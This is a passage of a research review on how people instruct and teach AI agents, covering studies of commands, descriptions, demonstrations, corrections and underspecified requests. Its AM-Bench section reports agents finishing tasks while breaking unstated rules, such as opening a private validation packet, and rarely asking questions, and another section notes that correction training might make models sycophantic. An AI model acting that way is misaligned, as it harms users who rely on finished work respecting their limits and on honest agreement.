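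Players gave more rewards per action as the lesson went on and they realised that the rewards were working. This doesn't help a standard reinforcement learner, which benefits more from early rewards, but it shows that people form a picture of the learner and adapt their teaching to it. In a second paper from the same year with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance about future actions. In a second user study, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures.

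Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked people how they would help a robot learn, without giving them an interface to teach it through. The 34 participants, recruited online, watched videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. Many of their 204 answers described familiar methods: praise, corrections, demonstrations and information such as a map of the room. But some people wanted to change the robot, for example by adding a sensor or a gripper, others wanted to simplify the task ("i wouldnt have that many vases"), and some would have left the robot alone. The study recorded only what people said they would do, and one investigator did the main coding. Still, an interface that accepts only feedback and demonstrations could not handle many of the suggestions.

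### What a learner has to keep track of

If people teach like this, the learner has to distinguish teaching from commanding. A participant in Ramaraj and colleagues' study built a wall, removed a block and said, "Feel free to try completing the wall." The researcher playing the robot recognised this as a test, not just permission, and replaced the block. A learner can also mistake teaching for a command, as VAL did when it took "I want to teach you to" as a request for an action called "teach". Even an agent that understands the words may not know whether "Put this one under travel" is an order about one receipt or a rule for all similar receipts. If it guesses wrong, it will either forget a rule it was meant to keep or learn one the teacher didn't intend.

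The learner also has to know which part of the task is under discussion. The same participant told the robot to put each block next to "the one you just placed", which makes sense only to a listener who remembers the last step. The participant later added that the blocks should form a horizontal line. This condition applied to every placement, so the robot would have been wrong to add it as a new step at the end.

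Ramaraj and colleagues propose handling this with SharedPlans, a theory that treats conversation as collaboration. The learner would record what each side believes, the purpose of each part of the conversation, and the objects in focus. In the wall lesson, the remark about the horizontal line would belong to a small lesson inside the larger one about building walls. The researchers used the theory to annotate part of a real lesson but did not build a learner that uses it.

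Finally, the learner has to show what it has understood, because people adjust their teaching to what they see. Ramaraj reports in *Enabling Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* that ten University of Michigan students who taught a robot the Tower of Hanoi liked getting feedback after every instruction. But a bare acknowledgement has limited value. When one person teaching wall-building asked why the robot couldn't build a wall, its script allowed it only to repeat "I cannot do that". Naming the missing concept would have told the teacher what to explain next. Even "I have learnt an example of a wall" doesn't show the teacher what the learner counts as a wall.

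### Prompting a model like a person

With language models, people no longer had to learn a restricted form of English, but they had little help in judging whether an instruction had worked. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people who weren't AI experts a tool for designing a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Participants changed a prompt when something went wrong instead of testing it systematically. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, they tried to fix errors without fully understanding them, and none used the part of the tool meant for systematic testing. Some participants with programming experience worried about whether their prompts would generalise.

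Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues identify two main obstacles. Participants expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would, and they drew general conclusions from too little evidence, such as a single conversation. One success is a reasonable test of a human colleague, who will probably follow the same instruction again, but it was a poor test of the language models of the time. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so the 2023 study is a weak guide to how often prompts fail now. But better models don't stop people from trusting a single success, and may encourage them to do so.

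### Teaching an agent to drive

In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) tested a way for people without technical training to combine instructions with demonstrations. The system's language model reads instructions such as "Stay within the grey track" and writes a small driving program. The program specifies which features matter, such as an upcoming bend, and how they should affect the steering and speed. The person's demonstrations then set the exact numbers in the program. The system shows a plain-English summary of its strategy, and the person can watch it drive, add or remove lessons, and train it again.

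Thirty-four people taught an agent to drive in a racing game, and 29 of them had little or no experience of developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations, which were used to train a standard neural network. Participants decided when to stop teaching and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for a fast agent.

| Measure | Instructions and demonstrations | Demonstrations only |
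|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the training track | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Amount of demonstration data | 5,455 | 9,699 |
| Usability score | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 35.9 | 28.5 |

The differences in speed and time could be due to chance, but the InterPReT group gave 44% less demonstration data. Their agents were also faster in unfamiliar conditions, by about 8 points on new tracks and from awkward starting positions on the training track, and by 11 points when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

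People wrote only about 55 tokens each, or roughly 40 words. Some instructions were vague ("speed up to go as fast as you can") and others were exact ("Desired speed is 70."). Apart from common advice such as slowing down for turns, most instructions appeared only once. Some participants could not reliably finish a lap, so they demonstrated separate stretches of the track. Others used terms from the strategy summary. After one summary used the term "border" for a feature that marked sharp corners, the user wrote a rule about when "border" was below 0.4. With that term, the user could refer precisely to part of the program while teaching in ordinary language.

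Besides being unable to give instructions, the demonstration group had a different kind of model and no summary. Zhu and colleagues partly controlled for these differences by retraining on the InterPReT group's data. Programs that the language model wrote without the users' instructions performed worse, and so did neural networks that used the instructions only to choose features. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the instructions with a structured program.

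Users in the InterPReT group didn't fully recognise how well their agents could drive on new tracks. They rated their agents more highly on the training track, but they weren't significantly more confident about new tracks, where their agents actually were better. The system also couldn't use an instruction to improve on a demonstration. If someone said "go fast" while driving slowly, it treated that slow speed as fast.

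### Steering a plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied people correcting a language model's plan for a team of agents. The prototype, AMBIPOM, shows the plan as a graph of steps and connections. The 13 participants worked at an industrial research lab and used language models at least daily, so they were not typical beginners. Each received eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, with a starting plan that could contain errors. They had to repair the plan and get the right answer.

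For half the questions, participants could send comments about the whole plan or edit the graph by hand. For the other half, they could also comment on a selected part, or merge and split steps, with or without the language model's help. Most people combined methods, typically making a broad change in words and then fixing details by hand. For changes to the plan's structure, seven participants preferred the model's automatic merging and splitting, four preferred comments on the whole plan, two preferred comments on a part, and none preferred manual editing. For changes to what a step meant, preferences were almost evenly split.

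Of the 178 written messages, 169 were commands to make a specific change, such as splitting a step or connecting two others. The other nine, mostly written during debugging, described a problem and left the model to find a solution. Experienced users who already know what they want changed may therefore give an agent little explanation. A command to split step 4, for example, doesn't include a reason, so an agent would have to infer when to do the same thing again. These users were repairing a plan for one question, though, and they might teach a lasting procedure differently.

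The extra tools reduced mental effort but didn't improve the results. Participants answered 71% of the questions correctly with the basic version and 63% with the full one, a difference of four answers out of 52 in each condition. He and colleagues also tested the revision methods automatically, using prepared feedback. On maths problems, rewriting the whole plan gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% for rewriting only a selected part. When rewriting a part, the model wasn't given the rest of the plan, so its changes didn't always fit. But one participant compared a complete rewrite to "rolling a dice" and feared that it would ruin a plan that mostly worked.

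Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Early in the session, participants often recalculated answers or inspected intermediate results, but as they tired, they checked less and accepted answers that looked plausible. Their trust in the model's automatic edits was fairly high, at 5.5 out of 7, although their general trust in language models had started at only 3.6.

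## When does telling work better than showing?

When teachers can choose how to teach, they mix several kinds of instruction in one lesson, which makes it hard to see what each kind contributes. Experiments that limit the teacher to one kind show this more clearly. Suppose an office worker has a software assistant that orders her lunch every day. She could teach it in four ways.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What the assistant still has to work out |
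|---|---|---|
| Command | "Order the lentil soup" | What to do when there is no lentil soup |
| Description | "I mostly care about the food being warm" | Which dish to choose today |
| Demonstration | She orders the soup while the assistant records it | Why she chose the soup |
| Correction | "Not the curry, it's too spicy" | What to order instead |

### Teaching a rule by chat or by example

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language with demonstration in a two-player online game. The learner steers a character around a screen with five objects in each corner and has eight seconds to collect some of them. Each object adds or subtracts a point, depending on a hidden rule about its colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). The teacher can see what the objects are worth but can't move the character. After each of the ten rounds, some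 teachers sent the learner chat messages, while others replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learners said what each of the eight possible kinds of object was worth.

Each pair had a rule at one of three levels of complexity. The simplest rules used one feature, such as colour. The intermediate rules combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. A standard measure of complexity is the number of times features appear in the shortest logical statement of a rule, which is 1, 4 and 6 for these levels.

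Among the 208 pairs who finished the game, learners taught by chat knew more about the rule, and their advantage was larger for more complex rules. According to the researchers' statistical model, chat multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest. But teachers using chat also struggled to explain the hardest rules.

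Learners who saw only demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, the learner might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. This tendency was only just statistically significant, but it fits the main result. Learners have to infer the rule from a demonstration, and many rules fit the same few examples.

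### When teacher and learner see different things

Sumers and colleagues suspected that language worked because teachers could name the features in the rule. They tested this with another 568 people, using only the simple and intermediate rules. Some teachers saw the usual display, while others saw the objects' positions and values but not their colour, shape or fill.

Without the features, chat teachers had to refer to particular objects, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". They wrote more, but their learners understood less. Even with the simplest rules, these chat pairs scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations. The demonstrations hardly changed. Three quarters of them earned the highest possible score for the round, which a teacher can do by looking only at the values.

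The two methods also divided the work differently between teacher and learner. With intermediate rules, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. Chat teachers and their learners both found it easy when they could both see the features, and hard when the teacher couldn't.

An earlier version of the game had already shown this weakness of language. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had 164 pairs collect objects worth between -10 and 10 points. Circles added points, triangles were worth nothing, and squares cost points, with the colour determining how many. The learners' average final scores were as follows.

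| Method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help on average.

In this version, chat had no real advantage even when the teacher could see everything, probably because a rough rule was good enough. A learner who picked up every circle would do well without knowing which colours were best. Learners who watched demonstrations relied more on this rule. Only learners who were taught by chat, and whose teachers could see the features, gave proper weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. But many of their teachers mentioned this combination first and explained only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

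Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting the details in words, though they didn't test this combination. Combining the two would suit software agents because a person and an agent often perceive the same screen differently. An agent that reads a web page's underlying code may not know which button "Click the green one" refers to, but a recorded click identifies it.

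### Simulated teachers

The players in these games already shared words for colours and shapes. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) tested whether language would still have an advantage without a shared vocabulary. They trained pairs of neural networks that began with no language. The teacher knew the value of each colour and shape, and the student had to choose the best of three objects. Some teachers could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, whose meanings developed during training. Others could send two demonstrations, each showing the best choice from a set of three objects.

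The researchers made the task harder by adding colours and shapes. With three of each, demonstration worked better than language on combinations of values absent from the networks' training. With four or more of each, language worked better, and students taught by demonstration got worse as the numbers rose. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good". The number of possible sets of three objects rises from 84 with three colours and three shapes to 7,140 with six of each.

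They also varied the teacher's competence by changing the share of possible value combinations that appeared in training, from 70% down to 5%. At 5%, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while students taught through language still did much better. In one such run the teacher used only two different messages, so each must have carried a rough generalisation about many situations.

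The simulations support the finding that language is better for complex rules, and they suggest that this advantage doesn't depend on an existing vocabulary. They are weaker evidence about incompetent teachers. The student trained on the same limited data as the teacher, so its own inexperience may explain part of the drop.

### Commands and descriptions

Commands and descriptions are both language, but they are useful in different circumstances. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model of the choice between descriptions and commands, which they call "instructions".

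The model is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly faces a new set of options, picks one and receives a reward. Its choice has no effect on the options it will face later. The reward function is

*R*(*a*, *w*) = *w* · *φ*(*a*)

where *φ*(*a*) lists which features option *a* has, using 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *w* lists what each feature is worth. The reward for an option is therefore the sum of the values of its features. The instructor knows *w* and the agent doesn't.

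A command names one option. An agent that interprets it literally takes that option whenever it is available and otherwise chooses at random. A description instead gives the value of one feature. The agent rules out every set of feature values *w* that contradicts the description, then favours the option with the highest expected reward. Since an undescribed feature could be good or bad, the agent treats its value as zero on average.

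Autonomy enters the model as the horizon *H*, the number of choices the agent will make after hearing a single message. When *H* is 1, the instructor supervises every choice. The value of a message is

*U* = (1/*H*) *U*<sub>present</sub> + (1 − 1/*H*) *U*<sub>future</sub>

where *U*<sub>present</sub> is the expected reward from the current choice and *U*<sub>future</sub> is the average expected reward from later ones.

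The lunch assistant shows how this works. Suppose that warm food is worth 2 to the office worker and spicy food is worth -1.

| Day | Dish | Warm | Spicy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Curry | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Today | Lentil soup | Yes | No | 2 |
| Today | Cheese sandwich | No | No | 0 |
| Tomorrow | Chilli | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Tomorrow | Spicy noodle salad | No | Yes | -1 |
| Tomorrow | Cheese sandwich | No | No | 0 |

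If she says "Order the lentil soup", the assistant earns 2 today. Tomorrow there is no soup, so it picks one of the three dishes at random and earns (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0 on average.

If she says "Warm food is worth 2" instead, the curry and the soup look equally good today. The assistant picks one at random and earns (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 on average. Tomorrow the chilli is the only warm dish, so the assistant orders it and earns 1.

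The command is better today, 2 to 1.5, but over both days it averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while the description averages (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25. If every later menu is like tomorrow's, the five-day averages are 0.4 for the command and 1.1 for the description. The command reflects everything the office worker knows about today's menu, including her dislike of spice, but it is useless once the menu changes. The description applies to any menu, though it leaves out her dislike of spice.

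An agent can learn more from a command by asking why the instructor gave it. The office worker asked for the soup, which differs from the curry only in spice and from the sandwich only in warmth, so she must dislike spicy food and like warm food. An assistant that reasons this way will avoid the noodle salad tomorrow. It still can't tell whether she would prefer the chilli or the sandwich, so it picks one of them and earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.

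Sumers and colleagues call an agent that makes such inferences a pragmatic listener. It needs to estimate how far ahead the instructor was thinking, because a message meant only for today may be a poor guide to lasting preferences. It can do so from the message itself, since instructors thinking only about the present tend to give commands.

In a test of the model, 99 people advised tourists on picking mushrooms, choosing each message from a menu of commands and descriptions. They mostly used commands for tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for those who would also visit other patches. A literal agent that followed their advice earned an average of 0.79 per future choice. A pragmatic agent that estimated both the adviser's preferences and how far ahead the adviser was looking (the horizon) earned 0.94. Pragmatic agents that assumed a fixed horizon earned less,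 at 0.83 and 0.91.

Contrary to the model's prediction, people often avoided exaggeration even when it would have earned the tourist more. For example, they said a feature was worth 1 when that was true, although claiming 2 would have led the tourist to better choices. The agent in the experiment was also certain to understand every message, which is often not the case in real teaching.

### How many examples is a description worth?

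In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured the value of a description as the number of examples a learner would need to do equally well without it. In their model, a task consists of *d* unknown numbers, and each example gives noisy information about them. A description supplies an estimate of all *d* numbers with precision *c*, so a more specific description has a higher *c*.

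A learner with only the description has an expected error of *d*/*c*, where *d* is the number of unknown numbers and *c* is the description's precision. A learner that starts with almost no idea of the answer and sees *t* examples has an expected error of *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1). The two errors are equal when *t* = *c* + *d* + 1. With five unknown numbers and a precision of 100, the description gives the same expected error as 106 examples.

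This assumes that the description is about the right task. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, its value in the same setting falls to fewer than five examples, and making the description more specific barely helps. The learner can't tell whether to trust it, and a confident mistake does a lot of damage. Examples solve this problem because the learner can check the description against them. Once the learner has seen 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth about 83 more examples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend giving examples alongside any instruction that may be wrong, for instance because it is out of date.

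They then tested whether language models use descriptions this well. The models had to estimate an unknown average from a few sample numbers and a sentence that said roughly where the average was. When that sentence was as informative as 36 samples, none of the five models that answered without reasoning got even a third of its value. When the models could reason step by step before answering, four of the six tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, did almost as well as an ideal learner. However, the prompts stated the description's precision as a number, whereas ordinary instructions rarely indicate how precise or trustworthy they are.

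Descriptions can also replace examples when developers fine-tune a model (adjust its weights through further training). In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the code of programs without showing it what those programs did with particular inputs. A single piece of code could replace up to 100 worked examples, but only if the model had also trained on other programs with both their code and examples of them running, from which it could learn how code relates to behaviour. Even then, the model followed the code less reliably than when the code was in its prompt.

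### Explanations and examples in a grammar book

Grammar books contain both explanations of a language and example sentences with translations, so researchers can use them to compare telling with showing. Results on a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book had suggested that a language model could translate Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from its training data, with a 500-page grammar book in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its examples and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Higher scores below mean that the model's translations matched the correct ones more closely.

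| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Translated words and sentences | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Sentences with word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 | 22,700 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |

The explanations helped, but less than the translated examples, even though they were more than four times as long. Adding the explanations to the best set of examples for each direction would have made almost no difference.

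Explanations did help with a grammar task. When Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words out of order, its results were up to 8% better with a summary of the language's main features than with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information if its form suits the task, but they found no evidence that long explanations helped with translation.

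Later work has used stronger models than Gemini 1.5 Flash. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) disguised ten well-known languages by swapping their letters, to create "new" languages that were easy to evaluate. GPT-5.1 was given word meanings, example translations and notes on grammar. This helped it translate into English, but its translations into the disguised languages were hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. On a strict measure that counts errors, only 11.9% of the translations into English and 1% of those out of it did better than the worst possible score.

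Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a clue to why explanations help so little in *Reasoning over Grammar*. They gave models the dictionary entries and grammar rules relevant to each sentence, and compared two ways of presenting the rules. One was a plain list. The other applied the rules to the sentence step by step, leaving blanks for the model to fill in with the meaning of each word and phrase.

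The step-by-step version was better for almost every model. It raised the average rating of Gemma 4 31B's translations from 43 to 65 out of 100 on sentences in Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers, and from 60 to 63 on Xibe, which is spoken in northwest China. Another language model rated each translation by comparing it with a correct one.

The models' main difficulty therefore seems to be working out how to apply the rules, since both versions contained the same ones. But the comparison is imperfect because the steps came from experts' annotations and showed how the words in the sentence relate to each other, which a list of rules doesn't fully reveal. When Pei and colleagues trained smaller models to write the steps themselves, the models learned the format but often got the analysis wrong.

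For translating an unfamiliar language, the evidence therefore still favors examples over explanations, although none of these studies tested the strongest current models. The result doesn't extend to every kind of task. An explanation is most useful when the learner can already carry out what it describes. The flood-risk skill in SkillsBench, for example, helped so much because agents already knew how to apply the method it named.

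### Corrections

Corrections have an advantage over other kinds of instruction because the instructor has already seen what the learner did and can address that particular mistake. They can also supply information the learner would not have found alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions models made with and without the user's feedback. On realistic data, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

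Corrections work less well on hard reasoning problems. In their 2026 study of lessons with a model as teacher, Klissarov and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on mathematics, visual puzzles, programming and other reasoning tasks. The teacher had the correct solution and gave hints after each wrong answer, but revealed the solution in only about 0.3% of cases. All four models still left many problems unsolved after several rounds. GPT-5 made better use of the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a set of mathematics problems where their first answers were about equally accurate. The ability to use a correction is therefore partly separate from the ability to solve the problem unaided.

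The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics lessons of this kind, rewarding it if it eventually reached the right answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on mathematics problems that allowed only one attempt. They tested both copies in other subjects, again with a teacher.

| Test with a teacher | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained on lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
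| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% |

Training on lessons raised the average by 7 points, while training on single attempts did not change it. Two thirds of the gain came from the language puzzles. On hard mathematics problems, the trained model did almost as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also improved on eight of ten tasks that had no teacher, including poker and Wordle, but got slightly worse at editing code and at a word-chaining task.

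In one conversation that Klissarov and colleagues reproduce, the untrained model repeated the same wrong answer after two detailed corrections, while the trained model changed its approach and solved the problem. The researchers acknowledge that such training might also make a model sycophantic, or too willing to agree with the user. Human instructors are sometimes wrong, but the teacher in these lessons always had the right answer, so the model had little reason to learn when to reject a correction.

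*Feedback Friction* (2025) gives further evidence that the problem lies with the learner. The models it tested received feedback based on nearly complete correct answers but stopped improving before they had fixed all their mistakes. For Claude 3.7 with reasoning, the strongest of them, most of the remaining errors came from failing to incorporate the feedback rather than from faults in the feedback.

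One reason may be that the wrong answer stays in the conversation, where the model can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that write short commands to use software tools. After a command failed and returned an error message, the models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, although none would have written it beforehand. Most of this effect came from having the failed command in the text, regardless of the error message's content.

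This suggests removing the mistake from the text as well as explaining it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) compared sending a correction as a new message with editing the faulty part of the answer and letting the model continue from there. Editing worked better on logic, mathematics and science problems, even when the feedback was incomplete and the model had to find the right value itself. The models tested were small, so stronger ones may benefit less. But a user who can edit an agent's draft or plan has good reason to fix the faulty passage before the agent continues.

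## What happens when the instructions leave something out?

Users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a mistake caused by a missing instruction can be hard to notice. An instruction is underspecified if it leaves out something the task needs or states it vaguely. Rosie and VAL found such gaps when they got stuck on unknown words or steps, which triggered VAL's recursive clarification. A language-model agent rarely gets stuck like this because it can almost always make a plausible guess and continue.

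### Three kinds of gap

Suppose an office worker wants to tell her assistant, "Turn the receipts in my Leeds folder into a claim on the finance portal. Don't charge anything to a client without asking me." She could forget to mention the goal (a claim), the context (which receipts and which portal) or the constraint (no client charges without permission).

| What is missing | What she says | What might go wrong |
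|---|---|---|
| Goal | "My receipts are in the Leeds folder. Don't charge anything to a client without asking me." | The assistant adds up the receipts and stops |
| Context | "Turn my receipts into a claim. Don't charge anything to a client without asking me." | It searches several folders and claims for the wrong trip |
| Constraint | "Turn the receipts in my Leeds folder into a claim on the finance portal." | It files a complete claim, with the hotel charged to a client |

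She would probably notice the first two mistakes as soon as she looked at the result, but she could easily miss the third because the claim is finished and the amounts are right.

### Finished work that breaks a rule

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how each kind of gap in the instructions affects an agent's work. They took 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report, scheduling a meeting across time zones and setting permissions on a folder, and adapted them from two existing benchmarks. Each task has one full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

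Automated checks judged each run on two criteria, and a run succeeded only if it met both. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps. It was compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full version, including any the agent never saw.

| Version of the instructions | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
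| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the vague and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context cut it by 51.3 points, and agents used 62% more tokens than with full instructions, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

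Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every finished run. On a task about creating online storage, for example, agents finished the job in 49 of 60 runs and broke a rule in all 49, though a check of the result alone would have counted those runs as successes.

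The 73-point fall overstates what happens when a user forgets to mention a rule. In the meeting task, the full request includes a ban on opening a private profile and a "validation packet", and the descriptions of the tools that open them include warnings that the material is private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints removes these warnings and adds an instruction to use any such material "that appears useful", so an agent that opened the packet was following a suggestion. The vague version keeps a general warning about secret material but describes the packet as used "to complete the final submission". Neither version shows what agents would do if the request only left the rule out.

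Nobody replied to the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed to complete the task. This explains part of the drop in completion when the goal was missing, where agents asked in almost a third of runs, but much of the drop has another cause. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken, and the agent had asked a question in only 55 of those 112.

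Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They assigned each run that contained a question the same agent's average result on the full instructions. This adjustment raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about them. Even these estimates are optimistic, because a reply might not supply everything missing and the agent might have broken a rule before it asked.

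GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest average success rates with full instructions but the lowest with incomplete ones, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rate with incomplete instructions, at 24.8%. Most benchmarks use complete instructions, so their rankings may be a poor guide for users who write incomplete ones.

### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

Research reports can look finished in a similar way. Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write long answers with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, on questions from existing benchmarks and on less specific versions of the same questions. They judged every answer by what the original question asked for.

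Removing even one kind of detail, such as the place and period of interest, made the research agents' answers significantly worse at meeting the user's need, but the sources still supported the claims about as well as before. The agents searched more widely, and their search terms drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. They often failed to notice that a question lacked something important, and when they did notice, they often continued without asking. Checking the citations in such a report will reveal few extra faults, because the agent has carefully researched a slightly different question.

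To make the less specific questions realistic, Wen and colleagues first studied how three junior researchers used one of these agents over two weeks. They collected 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording added information: the scope of the question in 45% of these cases, precise technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The sample is small, but it suggests a limit to what an agent can learn by asking questions at the start. The researchers added these details only after seeing a first answer, and they might not have been able to supply all of them earlier.

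### How quickly an answer loses its value

When the user does know the answer, it helps most before the agent has acted on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of information (VOI):

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0)(1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(0) is how much the missing information would improve the result if the agent had it from the start, and VOI(*t*) is how much it would help at a later time *t*. *C*(*t*) is the share of the work, from 0 to 1, that the agent has already committed based on a guess.

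Suppose the expenses assistant files a correct claim 80% of the time when it knows which folder to use and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Learning the folder at the start therefore raises its success rate by 40 percentage points. If it has already done a quarter of the work based on a guess, learning the folder raises the rate by at most 30 points, and if it has done half, by at most 20.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of a submitted claim but not of a draft it can delete and restart. The value can also fall faster than the bound requires, because fitting new information into half-finished work takes effort and can introduce errors. Gulati and colleagues formally define *C* as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this would make information about the goal worthless after a single step that depended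 on it, so the bound makes more sense if *C* is a share of the whole task.

They measured how the value of an answer changes with time, but not *C*. In 84 incomplete tasks, the missing information arrived as a message from the user at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Three or four models attempted each task three times under each condition. The scores below are pass@3, the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means the file or data source to use, which AM-Bench counts as context.

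| What was missing | Full instructions | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tool use) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input (tool use) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal (software repair) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint (software repair) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

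On the tool-use tasks, agents that received a missing goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as those with full instructions. At 30%, most of the benefit was gone. One task asked for data in a format suited to a spreadsheet, but the user wanted a CSV file. Without further information, the agents produced JSON. Those told about CSV at 10% got it right, while most of those told at 50% had to discard several steps. By 90%, they had all finished in the wrong format.

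These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. The result comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded when the agent received the goal at 10% and 9 when it received the goal at 30%. The value of supplying missing inputs fell more gradually with delay, perhaps because agents could partly make up for them by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables to find out.

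The study's data on software repair contradict the claim in its abstract that clarification of any type is worse than none after the halfway point. Learning about a constraint 90% of the way through a task still raised pass@3 from 0.56 to 0.68, and information about goals, inputs and context also helped at that stage, probably because an agent can go back and edit code. On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at 90% made practically no difference (0.39 compared with 0.40), and only late information about inputs looked harmful. A user who realises halfway through that they forgot something should therefore usually still mention it, at least if the agent can revise its work.

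Timing made little difference in a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, because the models usually failed even with full instructions. Delay still wasted effort. The share of actions taken beforehand that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the information came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted effort.

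### How often agents ask

AM-Bench gives the best evidence of how often agents ask questions without encouragement, since its published requests don't invite them. The rates in the table above range from 4.9% for missing constraints to 31.8% for missing goals. They also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of its runs with incomplete instructions in NullClaw, but in only 3.0% in OpenClaw. A user whose assistant never asks questions may therefore need to change the harness rather than the model.

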